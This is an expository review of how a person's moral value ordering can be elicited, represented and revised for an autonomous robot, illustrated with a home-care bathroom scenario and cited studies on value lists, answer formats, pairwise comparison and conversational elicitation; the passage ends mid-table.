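# Eliciting and updating a person's moral value ordering for an autonomous robot

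## What value elicitation is and when a robot needs it

Value elicitation gives a machine a person's moral priorities before it has to act on them. The person ranks their values, and a robot or software agent uses that ranking to make decisions when nobody is available to consult. Afterwards, the person reviews what it did and corrects the ranking. The idea overlaps with machine ethics, which tries to build agents that follow ethical principles, and human factors research, which studies how people and machines divide work. Most experiments have used simulated agents, not physical robots.

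Suppose a home-care robot sees an older woman struggling on her way to the bathroom. It can go in to help her, wait outside the door, or call her husband. Going in best protects her from a fall, but it puts a machine with a camera in the bathroom with her and takes over something she may still want to do herself. Waiting outside respects her privacy and independence but leaves her at risk. Calling her husband brings help from someone she knows well, but the help arrives later and she then depends on him to use the toilet. Better sensors would not settle which option to choose, because the options protect different things. The woman probably has a view about which is best, and her neighbour might have the opposite one.

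A robot with no instruction from her will still do something, and its choice is unlikely to be neutral. In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) built 8,707 synthetic household scenes, each with an image from the robot's viewpoint and several plausible actions that favour different values. They tested ten vision-language models (models that take in both images and text) of the sort roboticists use as planners, and counted each choice as a win for the value behind the chosen action over the values behind the others. Safety and accommodation (fitting in with what people are doing) scored high, while privacy scored low across several models. The test has no correct answers, so a low privacy score shows a leaning rather than a mistake. But a planner with that leaning would be more likely to go into the bathroom, whatever the woman thinks about it.

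### The terms

A value is something a person holds to be important in judging actions, such as safety, privacy or independence. Drawing on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) write in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* that values extend beyond any particular action or situation. They also note that values influence people's decisions, particularly when values conflict, but that people are not always conscious of them. This makes elicitation harder than asking someone to rank a list of values.

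A norm is a rule for a kind of situation, such as knocking before opening the bathroom door. A preference ranks one option above another and need not be moral, as with preferring tea to coffee. The literature uses these words somewhat loosely. Han and colleagues, for instance, classify safety and privacy as household "norms". Abbo and colleagues place independence under autonomy and contrast it with the risk that a user becomes physically dependent on the robot. A robot that always helps, and helps well, can therefore still reduce the independence the woman values.

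A value ordering is a person's statement of which values take priority over others. It may contain ties and gaps, and it may differ between situations. For example, a person may put privacy before safety in the bathroom but safety before privacy on the stairs. A morally salient decision is one in which moral values or ethical guidelines are at stake, such as whether the robot opens the door, but not which towel it fetches.

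### One round

van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2020), in *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams*, define value elicitation as the work that makes human moral values explicit and transfers them to an artificial agent. They add that people can do this once, iteratively or continuously. The definition joins two jobs that can fail separately. The woman may state priorities that she does not really hold, or she may state the right ones and the robot may end up with something else.

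In the iterative version, one pass through the procedure is a round. For the home-care robot it might go like this:

1. On a quiet afternoon the woman says how her values rank. In the bathroom, privacy comes first, then independence, then safety.
2. Software turns her statement into a value model, the robot's internal representation of her values and their order or weights.
3. Some mornings later she is holding on to the wall by the bathroom door. The robot has to recognise that the situation is morally salient, a task that van der Waa and colleagues call moral supervision. It then compares its three options under her ordering and waits outside.
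4. She asks why it just stood there. The robot lists what counted: privacy and independence for waiting, the risk of a fall against.
5. She realises that she meant privacy to come first only while she can stand unaided. She changes the ordering for the case where she cannot, and the next round begins.

The last step is why a single elicitation is rarely enough. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) analysed 172 papers and defined value alignment as an ongoing process between humans and agents. One risk that recurs in those papers is that people cannot anticipate every situation an autonomous agent may face, which Eliezer Yudkowsky called "unforeseen instantiation". The woman, for example, answered honestly on the quiet afternoon but had not pictured the wall.

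### Why settle priorities beforehand

A robot needs a person's values elicited in advance when a human cannot make the decision at the time. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) describes two conditions under which this happens. Some decisions must be made too fast for a person, as in missile defence. Some agents work where communication is too unreliable for anyone to steer them, as in underground search and rescue.

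Supervision also becomes harder as the number of robots grows. The 2020 paper describes a hypothetical operator who supervises surveillance drones and steps in when one is about to profile or warn somebody. As the drones multiply, the operator loses track of what each is seeing, and the profiling and warnings come too often or too seldom. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about software agents that handle dozens of items an hour. It draws on Thomas Sheridan's account of supervisory control, in which a supervisor plans the task, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes, and learns for next time. Monitoring is the part people do worst over long stretches, because their attention drifts and odd events start to look familiar, and more automation makes it less feasible. So the useful human work moves to before and after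 the task, when elicitation and revision take place.

A home-care robot meets these conditions only some of the time. A fall takes a second or two, and the husband may not pick up the phone. Often, though, the woman is there and able to answer, and then the robot should probably just ask her. It needs a stored ordering when she cannot answer, or when asking her through the door would itself be an intrusion.

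The 2021 paper describes two other divisions of work that leave the morally salient decision to a human. In one, the agent only advises. It learns from people's past decisions, recommends an option, and explains the recommendation, and the human decides everything. The agent needs no explicit value model. But the advice can bias the human without being noticed, the human's workload does not fall, and people under time pressure may ignore the explanations. This arrangement does not work when decisions have to be made faster than a human can make them.

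In the other, the agent keeps the ordinary decisions and passes the morally salient ones to a human, who can change the allocation. This lightens the load but still requires some elicitation, because the agent must know enough about human values to notice when a decision involves them, even if it can't resolve the decision itself. The weakness is that the human needs time to review the allocation and read the explanations, and without it the sense of control may be illusory. The 2020 version, in which the human stands by until the agent calls, has the same problem, because briefing the human may take longer than the decision allows.

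The bathroom case adds a problem, because the robot can only pass the decision to the husband by calling him, which is one of the three options in dispute. A robot that always refers hard cases to the family has already ranked the woman's privacy and independence below something else.

### Two designs for an agent that decides by itself

Both papers by van der Waa and colleagues describe such arrangements as team design patterns, which are reusable descriptions of who does what in a team of humans and agents. Each description includes the pattern's requirements, advantages and disadvantages. In the 2020 paper's "autonomous moral decision making" pattern and the 2021 paper's "supervised autonomy" pattern, the agent makes every decision during the task, including the morally salient ones, using values it received earlier.

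| | Autonomous moral decision making (2020) | Supervised autonomy (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Human's role during the task | None; the human is free for other work | Watches and may request explanations, in order to improve the next elicitation |
| Requirements | The elicitation captures the person's values adequately; the agent's decision model incorporates them adequately; the agent predicts morally sensitive decisions in time and understands their moral implications well enough | The value model is accurate enough for moral decisions; the explanations are accurate to the agent's reasoning |
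| Advantages | No human needed after elicitation; the agent does all other relevant work alone; people can trace moral decisions back to a controlled elicitation | The agent decides swiftly; people can repeat the elicitation and improve the agent step by step; explanations make the elicitation more targeted |
| Disadvantages | Beyond the state of the art at the time; adequate elicitation may prove impossible; hard to tell when to repeat it | People feel uncomfortable as supervisors; they cannot track every decision |

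The 2020 pattern requires what van der Waa and colleagues call a full artificial moral agent, one that makes moral decisions independently at human level or above. They doubted that anyone would build one soon, if ever. They also say that the pattern's main advantage, traceability, holds only if the elicitation was adequate and the agent's model is faithful to what was elicited.

Transferring a person's value ordering faithfully to a robot is still difficult. When Han and colleagues told ten models to put a particular value first, and that value conflicted with the model's default choice, the models picked a matching action in only 13 to 25 per cent of cases, compared with about 20 per cent for random choice. The test left out general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini, so it does not show what the strongest models can do. Still, we cannot assume that a robot will follow an ordering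 just because it has been given one.

The 2021 pattern adds a human who watches the robot and can use explanations of what it did. The woman cannot stop the robot halfway to the door, but she can influence it through the next elicitation. Explanations can help her target that change. Without them, she knows after a bad morning only that she disliked the outcome, and she might reasonably reorder all her values. If the explanation shows that the robot noticed the risk of a fall and ranked it last, she knows which value to move. If it shows that the robot never detected that she was unsteady, the fault lies in its perception and her ordering may be fine.

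The mechanism is plausible, but in 2021 it was a design hypothesis, and van der Waa and colleagues call the advantages and disadvantages of their patterns "hypothesized". It works only if people read the explanations, understand them, and change the right thing in response, and if the robot then behaves differently. Later sections review the experimental evidence on these steps.

### Whether prior instruction counts as control

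A system is under meaningful human control when it responds to human moral reasons and a human can answer for what it does. The term comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. *Meaningful human control* (2021) notes that many authors want humans to keep some control over such systems but disagree about what makes that control meaningful. An influential 2018 account by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven sets two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires that the system would have acted differently if the relevant human reasons had been different. Tracing requires that at least one person involved in the system's design or use understands what it can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it.

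For the home-care robot, we can test tracking by asking whether the robot would have gone in if the woman had put safety first. If it would have waited outside either way, her ordering did not affect its behavior. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) adds that tracking depends on reliable recognition of the situation, since a robot that mistakes her struggle for ordinary slow walking cannot respond to her reasons about struggling.

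The case for prior instruction rests on the fact that these conditions don't require the human to act at the moment of decision. Van der Waa and colleagues hold that a team can be under meaningful human control even if agents alone produce its actions, as long as its behaviour fits human values and ethical guidelines and the humans experience control, for example because they gave instructions beforehand and then saw the agents follow them. A human can also have full live control and exercise hardly any judgment. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) quotes a US delegation on the operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each strike that the weapon recommends.

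Baum and colleagues go further and argue that some reasons can only be supplied before the agent starts acting. They separate proximal reasons, which bear on one action now, from distal ones, such as plans, values and the commitments of a role. In their example, a software secretary declines meetings for a professor who heads a research group. Each refusal is sensible, but over a week most of the declined meetings are with students, which would appall the professor, who cares about supervising them. Checking decisions one at a time would not have caught this, because the commitment to students has to be in place before the agent starts, in a form that lets someone later check the whole week against it. On this view, the professor is responsible for giving instructions adequate to her role and for inspecting and revising them with enough care, but not for foreseeing each refusal.

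Some of the serious doubts about the idea come from people sympathetic to it. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes that commanders write directives before they deploy an autonomous weapon, but concedes that the effects of such weapons are hard to anticipate and limit. It also reports a call to ban autonomous weapons that select and attack people. Instructions written in advance are limited by what the writer can foresee. Revising them helps, but only after the first mistake, which is tolerable when a robot wrongly declines a meeting and much less so when the mistake results in a military strike or a broken hip.

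Baum and colleagues discuss another worry, from the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp, about whose reasons the system tracks. If a moral reason holds for everybody, a system that responds to it is not thereby under any particular person's control. They reply that the instructions encode reasons a person has through her roles, as supervisor or as member of an institution, and they accept that this limits their account to cases with such a person. The reply is slightly harder to apply to a household, where the woman, her husband and the care provider all have roles and their reasons may differ.

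Van der Waa and colleagues treat feeling in control as part of meaningful human control. In their simulation, the health professionals who tried supervised autonomy were uncomfortable with it and did not feel responsible for the agent's decisions. By this standard, supervised autonomy can fall short of meaningful human control even when it produces the right behaviour.

Baum and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, and of "oversight theatre", in which people write instructions and keep logs without really inspecting or revising anything. They argue that real oversight requires that a person can express the instructions as reasons, check the agent's conduct against them, and reliably change that conduct by changing the instructions. If a high-risk system cannot meet these conditions, they conclude that its owners should postpone deployment rather than lower the standard. If the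 woman changes her ordering and the robot still waits outside the door, her family should not yet leave that choice to the robot.

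## Choosing the values to ask about and the form of the answer

Before the woman with the home-care robot can put her values in order, someone has to decide which values to show her and what kind of answer to accept. Both choices limit what she can tell the robot. She can't rank independence if it isn't on the list, and if the answer format doesn't allow ties, she has to rank one value above another even when they matter equally to her.

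### General lists

The best-known general list of values is Schwartz's, which he developed by combining theory with an analysis of how people in different cultures rated the importance of values (*Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, 2025). One version, which *ValueCompass* (2024) uses to compare people with language models, has 56 values in ten types. A later revision has 19 values. Schwartz also holds that acting on any one value conflicts with some values and agrees with others, and *On Conforming and Conflicting Values* (2019) formalizes this. An ordering only matters when values conflict, so the conflicting pairs are the ones worth asking about.

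A list this broad is unlikely to leave out a whole area of life, but much of it will have little to do with a particular robot. *Identifying human values from goal models* (2023) matched Schwartz's ten types to the emotional goals in the designs for three pilots of one technology project, in Italy, Slovenia and the Netherlands. Of the 79 matches, 20 were to security and 15 to self-direction, but only four were to conformity and two to universalism. A user who ranked all ten types would spend much of the time on values that rarely came up. The general terms are also hard to apply. The bathroom case becomes roughly a choice between security and self-direction, and knowing which the user ranks higher doesn't settle whether the robot should open the door.

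### A list made for human-robot interaction

Abbo and colleagues drew up a list of values from research on social robots in healthcare, education and private homes. They screened 734 records, kept 43 papers, and extracted 235 passages that touched on values. They grouped these passages into 24 topics under nine values. Six experts in the philosophy and ethics of technology then revised the list in two online focus groups, leaving 26 topics under eight values: agency, connectedness, privacy, autonomy, equity, dignity, virtue and welfare. Each topic is either positive or negative. Under connectedness, for example, companionship is positive and replacing human company is negative.

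The HRI Value Compass is a web tool based on the list, in which a designer answers questions about the setting and then about each topic. In a pilot, 20 researchers in human-robot interaction used it on two written scenarios each (46 had signed up). Sessions took 70 minutes on average. The tool scored 68 out of 100 for usability, about average for a digital tool, and 70 out of 100 for mental demand. On a five-point scale, participants mostly agreed that it helped them find values they would otherwise have missed (4.05), but were close to neutral about using it in future studies (2.90). No comparison group worked without the tool, so the 4.05 rating reflects only the participants' impression.

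The Compass is a good starting point for whoever designs the questions, but it is too long to put to the woman herself. It also has gaps that matter for her. The focus groups included no patients or carers, and the surveyed papers came from North America and Western Europe. The review also left out service robots and physical assistive devices, so it only partly covers a robot that steadies someone on the way to the toilet.

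### How "independence" can go wrong

The six experts wanted autonomy to cover only freedom of thought and decision, so Abbo and colleagues moved independence from autonomy to agency, which concerns physical freedom. In the final list, independence means that the robot reduces the user's physical dependence on other people and that she can operate the robot without help.

If the woman ranks independence first, what the robot should do still depends on what she means by independence. Under the Compass definition, the robot should go in, because with its help she doesn't need her husband. It should wait outside if she meant doing things herself, and ask her if she meant making her own decisions.

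Omitting a value causes a different problem, because people may choose a listed value to stand in for it. If the list contains only safety and privacy, a woman who wants to manage alone will probably put privacy first because it is the closest option. The robot then stays out of the bathroom, as she hoped, but it still takes the kettle from her in the kitchen, where nobody's privacy is at stake.

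Overlapping values waste questions and can distort the result. If independence, agency and control are listed separately, the person has to say which matters more, even though she may see no difference between them. If the robot then adds up their weights, it counts one concern three times.

Her behaviour may not settle this, because different values can lead to the same behaviour, as *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* points out. She might shut the door for privacy or so that she can manage by herself. McKinlay and colleagues add that guidelines too often describe values vaguely and leave developers to interpret them, so a programmer will decide what the woman means by independence unless someone writes it down.

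### Lists for one context

*Axies* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that deals directly with overlap and definition. It starts with a collection of written opinions on one subject. A few annotators each read opinions one at a time and note the values behind them, giving each value a name and keywords. Software picks the next opinion to differ as much as possible from the opinions the group has read and the values the annotator has noted, so that nobody has to read them all. An annotator stops when several new opinions in a row leave the list unchanged.

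The group then combines its lists. The software shows the two most similar values first. The annotators merge them if they judge them to be the same, and otherwise can reword them to make the difference clearer. Finally, they write a defining goal for each value, stating what someone who holds it wants in that context. For economic prosperity during Covid-19, the goal was "being able to pay and afford what you need".

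Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022), in *What values should an agent align with?*, compared such lists with Schwartz's. Two groups of three annotators worked through opinions from two public consultations, one with 59,461 opinions on Covid-19 measures and the other with 3,221 on energy. Two policy experts and 72 crowd workers then assessed the lists. The Axies values were more specific to their context than Schwartz's and better suited to labelling opinions, and the method gave consistent results across groups. Liscio and colleagues also suggest that laypeople would find it easier to choose between landscape preservation and energy independence than between security and self-direction. This claim matters most for value elicitation, but they offer it as a conjecture. Their crowd workers labelled other people's opinions and did not rank their own values.

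The 2022 paper also shows why the definition of a value should fit the context. Privacy can mean being left alone or having control over one's information. The meaning that fits social media is control over information, but in the bathroom the woman may care more about being left alone, in which case a robot intrudes even with its camera off.

A single household doesn't have thousands of opinions to draw on. A care provider might collect them by interviewing many clients, but the resulting list of values would reflect the clients who spoke up and might miss something this woman cares about. Even a list drawn from real opinions needs cleaning. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) took a list from a Dutch energy consultation and kept only the values that annotators had marked at least 250 times. It also dropped "necessity", the view that certain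 technical steps are needed, as badly formulated and not comparable with the rest. A frequency cut-off makes sense for a population, but it could remove a rare value that matters most to one person.

So the person should be able to add values. In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), participants who discussed AI in research named values tied to the work, such as research reliability, as well as general ones such as respect. One entry, "lack of critical self-reflection", is a fault and would need restating as a value before anyone could rank it. For the home-care robot, a sensible procedure would be to start from the Compass, remove the values that the robot's actions can't affect, ask the woman what is missing, and record her own definition of each remaining value. None of these studies tested these steps together.

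### Forms of answer

With a list settled, the designer has to choose what the woman can say about it.

| Form | Example | What it can express | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ordering | Privacy, then independence, then safety | Which of any two values comes first | Ties, open pairs, how much more one value matters |
| Weak ordering | Privacy first; independence and safety tied | Equal importance as well as priority | Open pairs, how much more one value matters |
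| Partial ordering | Privacy before safety; independence not yet placed | Priority for some pairs, with others left open | How much more one value matters |
| Context-dependent ordering | Privacy first in the bathroom, safety first on the stairs | Priorities that change with the situation | Priorities in situations nobody listed |
| Numerical weights | Privacy 0.5, independence 0.3, safety 0.2 | How much each value counts against the others | Open pairs |

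A context-dependent ordering can be strict, weak or partial within each context, and weights can also vary by context. *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (2024), a simulation study, gives the example of an agent that weights health at 0.6 and privacy at 0.4 in a pandemic and reverses these weights in normal times.

Designers should distinguish a tie from an open pair. If the woman says independence and safety matter equally, the robot can let some other value decide. If she hasn't made up her mind, or finds the two impossible to compare, the pair is open, and treating it as a tie would attribute to her a judgment she hasn't made. A partial ordering also suits a group whose members agree only on some things. The "moral graph" in *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* records only where people broadly agree that one value is wiser than another for a particular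 context.

Weights carry more information than an ordering, but they are harder for a person to give. Weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 for privacy, independence and safety give the same order as weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. If each option either satisfies a value or fails to, independence and safety together outweigh privacy under the first set but not under the second. The woman may know that privacy comes first but not know which set describes her. If she supplies numbers anyway, the robot will treat them as precise.

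### How many questions it takes

There are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 strict orderings of n values. A yes/no question such as "does privacy come before safety?" has two possible answers, so the robot can distinguish at most 2^k orderings after k questions. Identifying the person's ordering therefore takes at least log₂(n!) questions, rounded up, in the worst case.

| Values | Strict orderings | Minimum yes/no questions, worst case | Questions to ask every pair |
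|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 120 | 7 | 10 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 16 | 28 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 22 | 45 |
| 26 | about 4 × 10²⁶ | 89 | 325 |

The last row shows how many questions it would take to rank all the Compass topics. Ranking the values separately in each context multiplies the number of questions, so five values in four contexts need at least 28 instead of seven. Asking for one general ordering and then only for exceptions would take fewer questions if her priorities rarely change between contexts.

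The minimum also assumes consistent answers. If the woman puts privacy before independence and independence before safety, an efficient procedure infers that privacy comes before safety and never asks. If asked, she might have said the opposite, and a few redundant questions would catch that. Inference saves far fewer questions when the ordering is partial, because the robot can't infer that a pair is open. In the worst case, it has to ask about every pair.

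### Ethical profiles in a service robot

*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) uses context-dependent rankings to decide whom a robot should serve first. In its example, a robot in a shopping mall is guiding Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom, when Bob, who is elderly, interrupts to ask for the pharmacy. Both have supplied an ethical profile through an app.

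The profile ranks dispositions, which in this case are rules about who should get precedence. Each receives a rank from 1 to 5, where 5 is the highest.

| Give precedence to | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| People with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| Elderly people | 2 | 4 |
| Disabled people | 2 | 3 |
| People in urgency | 3 | 3 |
| People with health conditions | 5 | 3 |
| People with crowd anxiety | 3 | 1 |

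Formally, a profile is a pair (D, R), where D is the set of dispositions and R contains one ordering of D for each context. The rank of disposition d in context C is rank(d, C), and d₁ stands at or below d₂ in that context when rank(d₁, C) ≤ rank(d₂, C). Reichert and colleagues call these partial orders, but every disposition in the example has a rank, so every pair can be compared and the result is a weak ordering. With six dispositions and only five ranks, at least two must tie, but the user gives only six ratings, whereas a strict ordering of six could take ten yes/no questions.

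*RobEthiChor*, an earlier system from an overlapping group of researchers (Memon, Filippone and colleagues), shows how ranks change with context. One user ranks precedence for injured people at 3 in an airport and 4 in a hospital. She ranks precedence for people travelling with pets at 2 in the airport and "not applicable" in the hospital, which means that the question doesn't arise there, not that she is undecided.

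When Bob interrupts, the robot negotiates with itself, taking each user's side in turn:

1. It makes an offer for Bob: go to the pharmacy, because he is elderly.
2. It scores the offer by Alice's profile. Elderly people get 2. Her own full claim gets 4 for the child and 3 for urgency, so 7. An offer succeeds only if it beats the other user's full claim, and 2 − 7 = −5, so the robot rejects it.
3. It makes a counter-offer for Alice and reveals one of her conditions, the child. By Bob's profile this scores 5, against 4 for his own age. The difference is positive, so the robot accepts and keeps guiding Alice.

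If the robot had revealed Alice's urgency first, the score would have been 3 against 4. Bob has nothing more to reveal, so the negotiation would have ended without agreement. A default such as first come, first served would then have left the robot with Alice anyway.

The definition of a profile uses only the order of the ranks, but the negotiation adds them up, so they behave like weights. Under Bob's profile, someone who is both disabled and in a hurry scores 6 and beats someone with a small child, who scores 5. If Bob had given his three tied dispositions a 2 instead of a 3, his ordering would be the same, but the disabled person in a hurry would score 4 and lose. An app that collects such ranks should tell users that the gaps between ranks affect the outcome.

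Reichert and colleagues tested the framework in simulation with ten invented users. In all 90 cases the outcome matched the one the researchers had worked out by hand from the users' profiles. This shows that the software applies profiles as designed, but real users might still disagree with the outcomes or struggle to express their priorities as ranks. The earlier system ran on real robots. Pairs of robots agreed in just over 73 per cent of scenarios and had to fall back on built-in rules in the rest.

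Reichert and colleagues also acknowledge that designers may build in their own ethical beliefs when they choose the dispositions, and they recommend involving ethicists or user groups. If Alice thinks that whoever has waited longest should go first, she cannot express that in her profile.

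## Asking a person to state priorities

Once the list of values and the form of answer are chosen, the methods in this section ask the woman to say directly which values matter more to her. The robot could instead infer this from what she chooses or does, but her habits may mislead it. For example, she may let her husband help her every morning and still want to manage alone. *AI Alignment Dialogues* (2023) similarly argues that agents that help people change their behaviour should support how people want to act in future, whereas records show only how they act now. Talking also lets people convey general concepts, such as independence, directly.

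| Method | What the person does | Effort for five values | What it yields | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Scores each value, say from 1 to 5 | Five short answers | A rough order with ties | Everything gets a 4 or a 5 |
| Ranking | Puts the whole list in order | One task, easier with cards than by ear | A complete order | The middle places are guesses |
| Paired comparison | Says which of two values comes first | Seven to ten answers | An order and a check on consistency | Cycles |
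| Policy questions | Picks a rule for a type of situation | One answer per type of situation | Rules the robot can apply directly | The rule doesn't carry over to other situations |
| Conversation | Answers an agent's questions in her own words | Several turns for each value | Values linked to particular activities | Abstract answers and misunderstandings |
| Group deliberation | Ranks, discusses and ranks again | Two questionnaires and a meeting | Rankings, with the arguments behind them | The group's result hides who disagreed |

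### Ratings and rankings

Ratings are quick, but the woman can give safety, privacy and independence a 5 each. Those scores wouldn't be wrong, since all three matter to her, but the robot couldn't use them to decide which value to put first when they conflict. The simplest fix is to ask her to rank only the values she gave the top score.

Ranking makes a person choose between values from the start. But people often know what belongs at the top and bottom of a list and order the middle more or less arbitrarily, and the finished list doesn't show which positions are firm. An interviewer can ask which adjacent values the person wouldn't mind swapping, and record those as ties or undecided pairs.

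The way a scene looks can also change the order of people's priorities. *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) compared black-and-white 2D schematics with colour 3D animations of the same traffic scenes. One group of 103 people saw the schematics and another of 101 saw the animations, about a year apart. Most were students. The scenes covered 11 themes, each in a critical version, where injury was likely, and a non-critical one. For every scene, participants rated from 1 to 5 how relevant ten attributes were to what the vehicle should do. The attributes included physical harm, vulnerability, delay and preserving the car.

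In the non-critical scene about preserving the car, people who saw the schematic gave the car an average of 3.81 and physical harm 2.66, while people who watched the animation gave the car 3.11 and physical harm 3.38. A programmer who turned these averages into an ordering would put preserving the car first using the schematic ratings, but avoiding physical harm first using the animation ratings. Across the non-critical scenes, the average for physical harm rose only from 3.58 to 3.77, so the overall effect was smaller than this reversal suggests.

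Gros and colleagues conclude that animation makes people more utilitarian, by which they mainly mean more concerned with reducing harm. But people may instead have seen more danger in the animations without caring more about it. The animation group recognised non-critical scenes as non-critical half the time, compared with 60 per cent for the schematics group. The researchers also expected higher scores for "fair innings", the idea that everyone is entitled to a certain number of years of life, and didn't find them. The two formats differed in movement, colour, depth and detail, and the researchers didn't assign participants to them at random, so the study can't show which feature made the difference.

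The animations had some advantages over the schematics. People judged the scenes relevant 75 per cent of the time with animations, compared with 62 per cent with schematics, and 65 of 101 thought the list of attributes was complete, compared with 52 of 103. But eight people in each group proposed relevant additions, so animation did little to help people identify missing attributes.

Showing a person a film of an old woman falling would probably lead that person to rank safety higher for the home-care robot. The interviewer should present the scene the same way in every round, because otherwise a change in the ranking might reflect only a change in the presentation.

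### Comparing values in pairs

Choosing between two values, such as privacy and safety, is easier for a person than sorting a whole list. Asking about every pair also exposes inconsistent answers. For example, a person might put privacy before independence, independence before safety, and safety before privacy, which is a cycle that no ordering can fit. A ranking task can't reveal such a cycle because it only lets the person give a single ordering.

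With three values, anyone can spot a cycle by eye. For longer lists, the following procedure finds one:

1. Treat values that she called equal as a single value. For every other answer, draw an arrow from the value she put first to the one she put second. Draw no arrow for a pair she left open.
2. Look for a value with no arrow pointing to it, and remove it together with its arrows.
3. Repeat. If every value disappears, the answers contain no cycle. If some remain and each has an arrow pointing to it, there is a cycle among them.
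4. To find it, start at any remaining value, move to one that beats it, and continue until a value comes up a second time. The values between its two appearances form the cycle.

Suppose she adds comfort to her list and ranks it below the other three values. Every value then has an arrow pointing to it, so the procedure stops at once. We start from comfort and follow the arrows backward to privacy, then safety, then independence, then privacy again. Comfort isn't part of this loop, so we drop it, which leaves the three conflicting answers.

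When the person has given a strict answer for every pair, counting each value's wins is a quicker way to check for cycles. Five values without a cycle have 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins. If two values have the same number of wins, the answers contain a cycle.

When the list is short, the absence of a cycle is weak evidence that the answers reflect real priorities. Three values make three pairs, which a person can answer in eight ways. Six of those are consistent, so someone who answers at random avoids a cycle three times out of four. With five values, only 120 of the 1,024 possible patterns are consistent, and random answers avoid a cycle about 12 per cent of the time.

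### Repairing a cycle

When the woman's three answers form a cycle, it's better to show them to her together and ask what she was picturing than to have software delete one, which would be choosing her priorities for her. She may have been thinking of undressing when she put privacy above independence, of the kitchen when she put independence above safety, and of the stairs when she put safety above privacy. If so, recording the situation with each answer removes the cycle, and she can then rank the other pairs of values for each situation.

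She may also have used "independence" in two of its senses, in which case the list needs two entries.

If neither explanation fits, the interviewer can ask which answer she is least sure of and whether she would reverse it. Recording that pair as a tie, or leaving only that pair open, won't remove the contradiction, because her other two answers still imply an order for it. For example, if she keeps privacy before independence and independence before safety, privacy must come before safety. If she stands by all three answers, the robot has no ordering of these values for that situation. The record should then leave all three pairs open and include an instruction for what the robot does instead.

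### Policy questions

A policy question asks for a rule, as in "If you are unsteady in the bathroom and haven't called for help, should the robot come in, wait outside or phone your husband?" The woman doesn't have to think about the word "privacy", and the robot can apply her answer directly. Van der Waa and colleagues used a questionnaire to collect values for their triage simulation, which a later section describes.

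A rule that a person states for one situation is hard to apply to others. Someone who tells the robot to "wait outside" may want to protect her privacy or her independence, so the rule doesn't settle what the robot should do in the kitchen. Asking her which value the rule protects provides some of the missing information. The wording of the questions also matters, because she may answer differently when asked what the robot should do "if you might fall" than "if you are managing slowly", even though both can describe the same morning.

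The question should also be about the person the robot serves. Gros and colleagues asked what the vehicle should do, rather than what participants would do themselves, because they wanted an impartial view for society. The home-care robot needs the woman's view about her own bathroom. If she were asked about "an elderly person", she might well put safety first, even if she would choose differently for herself.

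### Talking with a conversational agent

Berka, Balata and colleagues (2022), in *Misalignment in Semantic User Model Elicitation via Conversational Agents*, built a voice agent that asks blind and partially sighted people which routes they could take on their journeys, which values each route supports or harms, and where they need help. The values are personal priorities in choosing a route, and the study involved no moral dilemmas.

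Seven people tried the first version in Czech, while an experimenter typed in what they said. They could name anything as a value, and many had trouble with the concept. Some named a bad thing, such as fear, which meant that harming the "value" was good. Others reversed the relation. For example, one person named "presence of a friend" as a value that swimming supports, but probably meant that a friend's company makes swimming better.

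For the second version, the researchers offered a fixed list of values: comfort, health, independence, safety, socializing, time-management and wealth. They also simplified the questions, added a tutorial and had people rate each value's importance from 1 to 10. Eight people used this version in English, with automatic speech recognition. The list seemed to help, and when people offered a word that wasn't on it, they usually chose a synonym of one that was. But some couldn't remember the seven options after only hearing them. The average usability score rose from 38 to 60 out of 100, which is still only marginally acceptable. Since so much changed between the versions, the increase can't be attributed to the list alone.

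Berka and colleagues sorted the misunderstandings into four levels: losing track of the conversation's structure, misunderstanding its concepts, not knowing how to answer, and being misheard by the agent. Trouble at an earlier level often caused trouble later, so they recommend simplifying the structure and concepts first. The agent repeated each answer for confirmation, but people sometimes confirmed a mistake because they hadn't noticed it or couldn't be bothered to correct it. The wrong answer then went into the model.

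People may also dislike the questions. Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2023), in *Acquiring Semantic Knowledge for User Model Updates via Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues*, had 13 adults in two focus groups read conversations between John and an agent that supports healthy habits. In one, John won't go running because it's raining, and the agent keeps asking questions until it reaches a value such as comfort. Most participants found this kind of probing annoying or beside the point, even when they understood its purpose. They thought the agent sounded sarcastic or passive-aggressive when it acknowledged John's values.

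Chen and colleagues suggest that people may hear a request for reasons as a demand for justification. That seems plausible, because most of the conversations followed a lapse by John. A calm interview before any lapse might go better. But the participants only read dialogues, and their average age was 26, so we can't tell from the study how an older woman would react to questions about her bathroom.

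### Answering on a screen

In a group of student projects at Delft University of Technology, participants answered questions about healthy habits through text, graphics or speech, then corrected the resulting model. Some questions were about a single action, such as whether drinking water is socially acceptable. Others compared two actions, such as drinking water and drinking sugary drinks. The questions measured how much an action supports a value, so the answers alone don't give an ordering of values.

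Kastelein (2023), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of User Values Elicited through a Textual Interface*, reports that all 15 users of one text interface changed something in their model. The average number of corrections for each design shows no clear winner:

| Interface | Separate questions | Comparative questions |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| Graphics | 1.3 | 5.3 |

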